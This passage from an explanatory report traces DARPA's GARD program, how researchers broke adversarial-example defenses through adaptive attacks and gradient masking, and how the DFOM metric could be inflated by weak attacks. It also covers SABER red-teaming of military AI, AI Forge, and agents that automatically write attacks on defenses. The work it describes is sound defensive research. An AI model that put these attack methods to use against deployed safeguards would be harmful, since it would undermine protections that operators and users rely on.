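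In another case, the designers "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues expected the defense to survive. It used one detector for each class and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted class did not recognize it. The designers tested it with an attack that could waste effort on detectors for other classes, although an attacker has to fool only one. Attacking one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors were set to reject 5% of clean pictures.

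A third defense's own evaluation used an attack that combined four objectives in one formula and ran a version of PGD that left out a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack, making a picture that the model got wrong with high confidence, then moving it back towards the original until it passed both of the defense's tests for tampering. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

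All of these attacks used known tools. The defenses' designers had the same tools, but they often reused an adaptive attack built for a different defense, or optimized a quantity that could increase without bringing the attack closer to success. Carlini complained in 2020 that new defenses often repeated the ICLR flaw of hiding gradients, even though their designers argued at length that they had avoided it.

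Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They did report every defense they picked. They also left open whether proper testing would show that some of the ideas can improve robustness.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" mainly concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, so passing a fixed set of attacks proves little about a new design. This is a problem for standardized benchmarks. AutoAttack, a widely used package of automated attacks, had already been tested on four of the paper's thirteen defenses. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made adaptive attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defenses that detect and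 reject altered pictures.

Benchmarks are still useful because every model faces the same attacks, so designers can't improve their scores by testing badly, and readers can compare models from different papers. RobustBench keeps its comparisons reliable by excluding some designs that tend to defeat standard attacks, such as classifiers whose gradients are zero. As a result, its ranking is most trustworthy for conventional networks with adversarial training, and much less useful for judging the new kinds of defense that DARPA wanted.

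### GARD's rule on published attacks

GARD did not prompt this criticism. The 2019 guidance is dated February 18, six days after the solicitation, and its acknowledgments name no funder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner credited the National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. The 2020 paper's acknowledgments do list a DARPA contract among Mądry's funding, but they do not name the program.

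In its solicitation, DARPA wrote that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" and that developing new ones was out of scope for the funded teams. If there were too few published attacks for a team's research, the government would negotiate changes to the work. DARPA gave no reason for the rule. Perhaps it did not want a defense program to produce new attacks.

The rule, read strictly, conflicts with the most important part of the guidance. Carlini and colleagues wanted designers to attack their own defenses, but GARD's designers could not develop new attacks for that purpose, and no published attack could have been tailored to a defense that did not exist yet. The evaluation team had more freedom, since it could adapt published attacks "as necessary to the Evaluation Scenarios". But DARPA's examples of adaptation were moving an attack into the physical world or into black-box conditions,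 and it did not mention redesigning an attack around a particular defense.

Tramèr and colleagues mostly ran standard methods with a better choice of what to optimize. Under a looser reading of the solicitation, GARD's evaluators could have done the same if DARPA counted the result as an adapted attack rather than a new one. The solicitation is unclear about whether such an attack would count as new.

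Other parts of GARD's design favored tough testing. DARPA told the defense teams to identify their algorithms' breaking points. It also wanted defenses to face "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the system and cannot query it. Such an attacker can make pictures that fool a substitute model and hope they fool the target too. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with this method because it is particularly good at defeating defenses that mask gradients. A separate team did the testing, so the people who wanted a defense to succeed were not the only ones attacking it.

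The choice of attack could completely change a team's score. In the earlier worked example, accuracy was 90% normally, 10% under attack with no defense and 50% with the new defense, for a DFOM of 0.50. Suppose an adaptive attack now lowers the last figure, M, from 50 to 12:

DFOM = (12 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 2/80 = 0.025

The defense comfortably passed the Phase 1 target of 0.3 in the first test, but the same model recovers almost none of the lost accuracy in the second.

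DARPA warned that a secondary measure, N − M, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense", but gave no such warning about DFOM. DFOM does account for an attack that is weak against every model, because accuracy without a defense then also stays high, leaving less for the defense to recover. But it doesn't account for an attack that works on the undefended model and fails on the defended one only because the defense hides the gradient. This was the usual problem with the ICLR defenses, and it would have given them an excellent DFOM.

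### Teaching people to break defenses

By the end of 2021, DARPA was paying more attention to how researchers tested their own work. DARPA (2021) described how researchers commonly expect a defense to work against many attacks, then find that minor variations defeat it. Its program had released public tools, including Google's Self-Study repository, a collection of "test dummies", or defenses known to be broken. Each represents a common approach to building a defense, and the learner has to evaluate it properly and find the fault.

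Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, two of the nine researchers behind the 2019 guidance, had written the course. Whatever the solicitation's rule on new attacks meant in practice, GARD was now distributing training in how to attack defenses, written by some of the field's leading critics. Draper compared this openness with cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a system had improved the technology.

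Draper expected less of the defenses than the critics did. In the interview with the Open Source Initiative, he called attack and defense a game of cat and mouse and doubted that any one defense could be perfect forever. He hoped that companies would install the best current defense and replace it when a better one appeared. Much of computer security works this way, but it only works if people can tell which defense is currently the best, and bad testing makes that hard.

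The testing problem continued after GARD's early years. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of the 12 language model defenses in their study more than 90% of the time.

Breaking defenses has taken skilled manual work, but AI agents may be able to do more of it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the descriptions and code of published image defenses, along with 24 defenses from the Google course, and asked them to write the attacks. In the conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defenses and 37% of the published ones. Those agents ran on models from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents using current models would probably do better.

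## How far did DARPA's funding change what academics worked on?

GARD was a large project for its field, though a small one for DARPA. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he thought it had 15 partners. He also said it was the largest project of its kind he knew of, and that there were smaller ones in universities and government. University teams developed most of the defense algorithms. IBM, the nonprofit MITRE and a contractor called Two Six Technologies did most of the testing.

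### Who got the money

According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. The 2024 request was less than 0.3% of DARPA's annual budget. DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 under its AI Next campaign.

Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland got $3.1 million over four years, according to the university's announcement, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. That is $775,000 a year, or about $130,000 for each of the six professors involved, probably enough for each to fund one or two doctoral students. Fifteen awards of that size would total about $46 million. This is only a rough guide to GARD's cost, since its partners did different kinds of work,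 from writing software to proving theorems.

Universities did not always lead their teams. Intel was the prime contractor in a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" project with Georgia Tech.

### What the teams planned to study

Goldstein's team planned to work on data poisoning and evasion attacks, in which small changes to an input give the attacker control of the output. They also wanted certified defenses and a better theory of why models are vulnerable. The systems they wanted to protect included copyright filters, terrorist-detection systems, supply chain software, and tools that authenticate video and audio. Goldstein said that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the security of machine learning in copyright detection or stock market bots.

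One of the few realistic attackers Gilmer and colleagues described was a pirate getting past a copyright filter, so here DARPA was paying for a problem that the critics would have recognized as real. Other parts of the plan were more conventional, such as certified defenses, which need an exact definition of the changes they cover, usually a norm limit. The theoretical work was to build on earlier research by Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson. The grant seems to have paid partly for new topics and partly for more of what the team already did.

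Intel and Georgia Tech went further from the standard problem. They started with object detection in still images and video, and looked for defenses based on "coherence" in space, time and meaning. A real person normally stays visible from one video frame to the next and appears in a plausible place. If a printed T-shirt makes a detector miss someone for three frames, a system that checks for coherence could detect the gap. This check does not depend on how much any pixel has changed. An attacker who knew about it could try to design a shirt that hides the wearer in every frame, so the defense would still need adaptive testing.

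Teams write their proposals to match a solicitation, so their plans probably overstate how much DARPA changed their research. Bounded perturbations remained a popular research topic. Bunzel's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, which covers all of GARD. Bunzel collected only defenses against bounded perturbations, so the count can't show how many other researchers moved on to patches, poisoning or audio.

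### The shared tools

Researchers without DARPA money could use GARD's software and data, which the agency promoted from December 2021. By May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing was also encouraging people to try them (DOT&E, *GARD*, 2022).

The Armory testbed runs an experiment from a configuration file that names the model, data, attack and defense. The experiment runs inside a container, a software package that behaves the same way on different computers. All the attacks and defenses follow a common format, so a researcher can replace one without rewriting the rest. These features make it much easier to repeat someone else's test. Researchers still have to do the skilled work of designing an attack around a new defense, which Tramèr and colleagues found very important.

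Two Six now reserves the original version of Armory for GARD's own teams and sends everyone else to a rewritten version, armory-library, which it described as under active development. Ecosyste.ms' listing for the original code, *armory-testbed*, shows 2,030 changes by 27 contributors, and three accounts made 57% of them. Nobody had changed the code in the year before the listing. The package had 227 downloads in a month, some of them probably automatic, and no other published package depended on it. These figures leave out armory-library, but they suggest that the original never had a large community outside the program.

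The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM helped develop, is a library of attacks and defenses that Armory relies on. ART is probably more widely used than Armory. According to DARPA, it started outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. DARPA did not create ART but helped it grow by adding datasets and evaluation methods through GARD. Draper said a Linux Foundation group for AI software had recognized ART as a "graduated" project because of its activity and growing number of users. He expected IBM to keep working on ART after 2024 and Two Six to do the same for Armory.

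APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Testing a physical attack normally means printing the patch and photographing it outside in different conditions, which is slow and hard for another laboratory to repeat. With a shared dataset, everyone can test on the same scenes. But the patches are fixed and could not have been designed to beat defenses invented later, so a new defense's success on APRICOT is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who had studied that defense.

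### The handover to the Pentagon

In 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Turek told an audience at a Washington think tank that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and that the AI office could adapt the tools to military needs. DefenseScoop's report of the talk gives no accuracy figures.

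A defense can be the best available and still miss GARD's targets by a wide margin. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection is a convenient yardstick, although it is not a GARD result. It gets 75.28% of images right under attack, and the best undefended model gets 99.5% right without one. If the attack reduces the undefended model to zero, then:

DFOM = (75.28 − 0) / (99.5 − 0) = 0.76

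This would pass the Phase 2 target of 0.7. Phase 3 required more than 0.95, which here means at least 94.5% accuracy under attack. The robust model is only 93.6% accurate on clean images, so it would fail Phase 3 even if the attack had no effect. GARD's scenarios used different data, but a defense that lowers clean accuracy by several points would have the same difficulty on any data.

About a year before GARD ended, Draper said that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go" on the program's theoretical objective. He wanted a number users could roughly judge their security by, like key length in encryption, but nobody had one for machine learning.

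### Would academics have done this work anyway?

DARPA did not start the boom in adversarial robustness research, which was well under way when Gilmer and colleagues criticized it in July 2018. DARPA itself described "a rapidly proliferating field" on its program web page, *GARD*. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quoted a January 2019 description in which DARPA said the field was "increasingly pessimistic" about defenses.

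The timing also makes it hard to credit GARD with the improvement in testing. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks by 2020. The contract for Armory has a fiscal 2020 number, so most of that change must have happened before researchers had GARD's tools. Carlini and others had been pressing for adaptive testing without the program's help.

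Other organizations also paid for related work. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported the work on obfuscated gradients, and Google employed several of the field's leading figures. Route Fifty reported that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, was looking for ways to protect personal information in training data. DARPA had left privacy attacks out of GARD, so the two agencies' efforts did not overlap much there.

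There is still a reasonable case that DARPA's money mattered. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said on a panel in September 2019 that less than 1% of AI research money went to vulnerabilities of this kind (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). If that was even roughly right, a program costing tens of millions of dollars could have made a substantial difference to the people working on them. But Matheny was arguing for more spending, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI research.

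Draper thought companies had done too little because most of their AI was not safety-critical. An attack on a film recommender does little harm, and self-driving cars, where an attack could be dangerous, were not yet common. Google's large role in the field counts against this argument. The argument is stronger for physical attacks, where experiments are slow and there were few paying customers for a defense. DARPA's requirement for physical tests and its spending on shared data probably changed this work more than research on defending small photographs, which was already a crowded area.

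Academics also influenced DARPA. The solicitation repeated complaints that academics were already making, and Draper came to DARPA from a university career in computer vision, the area where the first attacks appeared. He took over GARD shortly before work began, when its first manager had to leave unexpectedly. Academics had supplied so many of the program's ideas that it would be odd to treat it as a military agenda imposed on universities.

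### SABER and attacks on military systems

Gilmer, Carlini, Apruzzese and their colleagues had complained about how researchers chose and tested problems, not about who funded the research. By 2025 DARPA was making a similar complaint about the evidence for attacks. It wrote in *SABER*, its description of a new program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, that "theoretical" attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers had tested them in simulations or in physical surroundings much more controlled than a battlefield, so DARPA considered the risks to military AI "largely unknown".

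Six years after the GARD solicitation, DARPA still did not know how much the attacks it had paid academics to defend against would matter in combat. The attacks might work in the field, but hardly anyone had been able to try them on a working military system, and GARD excluded such systems.

GARD's teams could not develop new attacks or study military systems, but SABER reversed both rules. For SABER, DARPA asked only for attack techniques and tools and a way to combine them (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). The program is to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, and have it test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within three years.

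Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, thinks earlier work was "overly focused on the model". In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he listed other things an enemy could attack, including the sensors, the communication links, the data on its way to the model and the surroundings. Apruzzese and colleagues had made a similar point about Facebook's layered spam detection.

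The plan was for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then the same exercises with drones. The first exercises would also measure the attacking and defending teams' initial performance, so DARPA could tell whether the red team was improving. A final stage would turn the lessons into written procedures.

BAE Systems, a defense company, won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). That is more than Maryland's team received from GARD for four years. BAE's work combines attacks on AI with ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian said academics were interested in SABER too, but most university laboratories have no military vehicles to attack. SABER's results may also be too sensitive to publish, whereas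 DARPA wanted papers from GARD.

### AI Forge and the return to universities

DARPA has continued to pay academics for robustness research, and some of them have joined it in moving to newer systems. Furong Huang, a professor on Maryland's GARD grant, later joined a team with a $1.8 million DARPA award to develop benchmarks for language models, as the university reported in *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Much of the field was moving to language models anyway, so her move is not good evidence that DARPA caused the change.

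On June 1, 2026, DARPA and the NSF jointly launched AI Forge, a larger effort to direct university research. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works closely with them. DARPA drew up the list of problems partly from a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. Universities then propose ways to solve them. DARPA wrote in its guide for applicants, also called *AI Forge*, that focusing on these problems would help "steer the broader AI community" towards work that national security needs.

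In one of the guide's challenges, DARPA asks for defenses against adaptive adversaries, who interact with a system over time, learn its weaknesses and change their methods. The attacker may be another AI system that sends thousands of probes a second. The defenses are meant to recognize and respond to such probing while the system keeps working for legitimate users. DARPA also wants them to make attacks take more computing power and money. Apruzzese and colleagues had found that papers rarely give an attack's cost.

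In another challenge, DARPA asks for credible benchmarks, with realistic threat models and "uniform metrics for performance under adaptive attack", that are good enough to help officials decide whether to use a system. It had complained about "simplistic measures" of robustness in 2019, and since it is still asking for better ones, it evidently did not think GARD had solved the problem. The request is hard to fulfil because officials want a standard test that gives the same result each time, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a strong attack often has to be designed for one particular defense. A benchmark could standardize how much time, access and computing power attackers get and let them design the attack, but its results would then depend partly on their skill.

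AI Forge funds shorter projects than GARD did. DARPA first suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first round had a limit of $1.5 million, including overhead, and that each university could submit only one proposal. A year is short for a doctoral student starting on a new subject, so the money may mostly go to teams that already have suitable work under way. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and anyone else needs approval to take part, which could rule out many people in American machine learning departments.

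By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, including Maryland, MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Chicago, but joining commits a university to very little. No projects were active at that point, and DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards since.

The list of challenges for the second round was out by late October. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists only two for adversarial robustness: keeping a mission going against adaptive adversaries, and keeping AI secure and available after a compromise. Benchmarks no longer have their own robustness challenge. A new research area, AI assurance, covers the related question of when people can justifiably keep trusting a system as conditions change.
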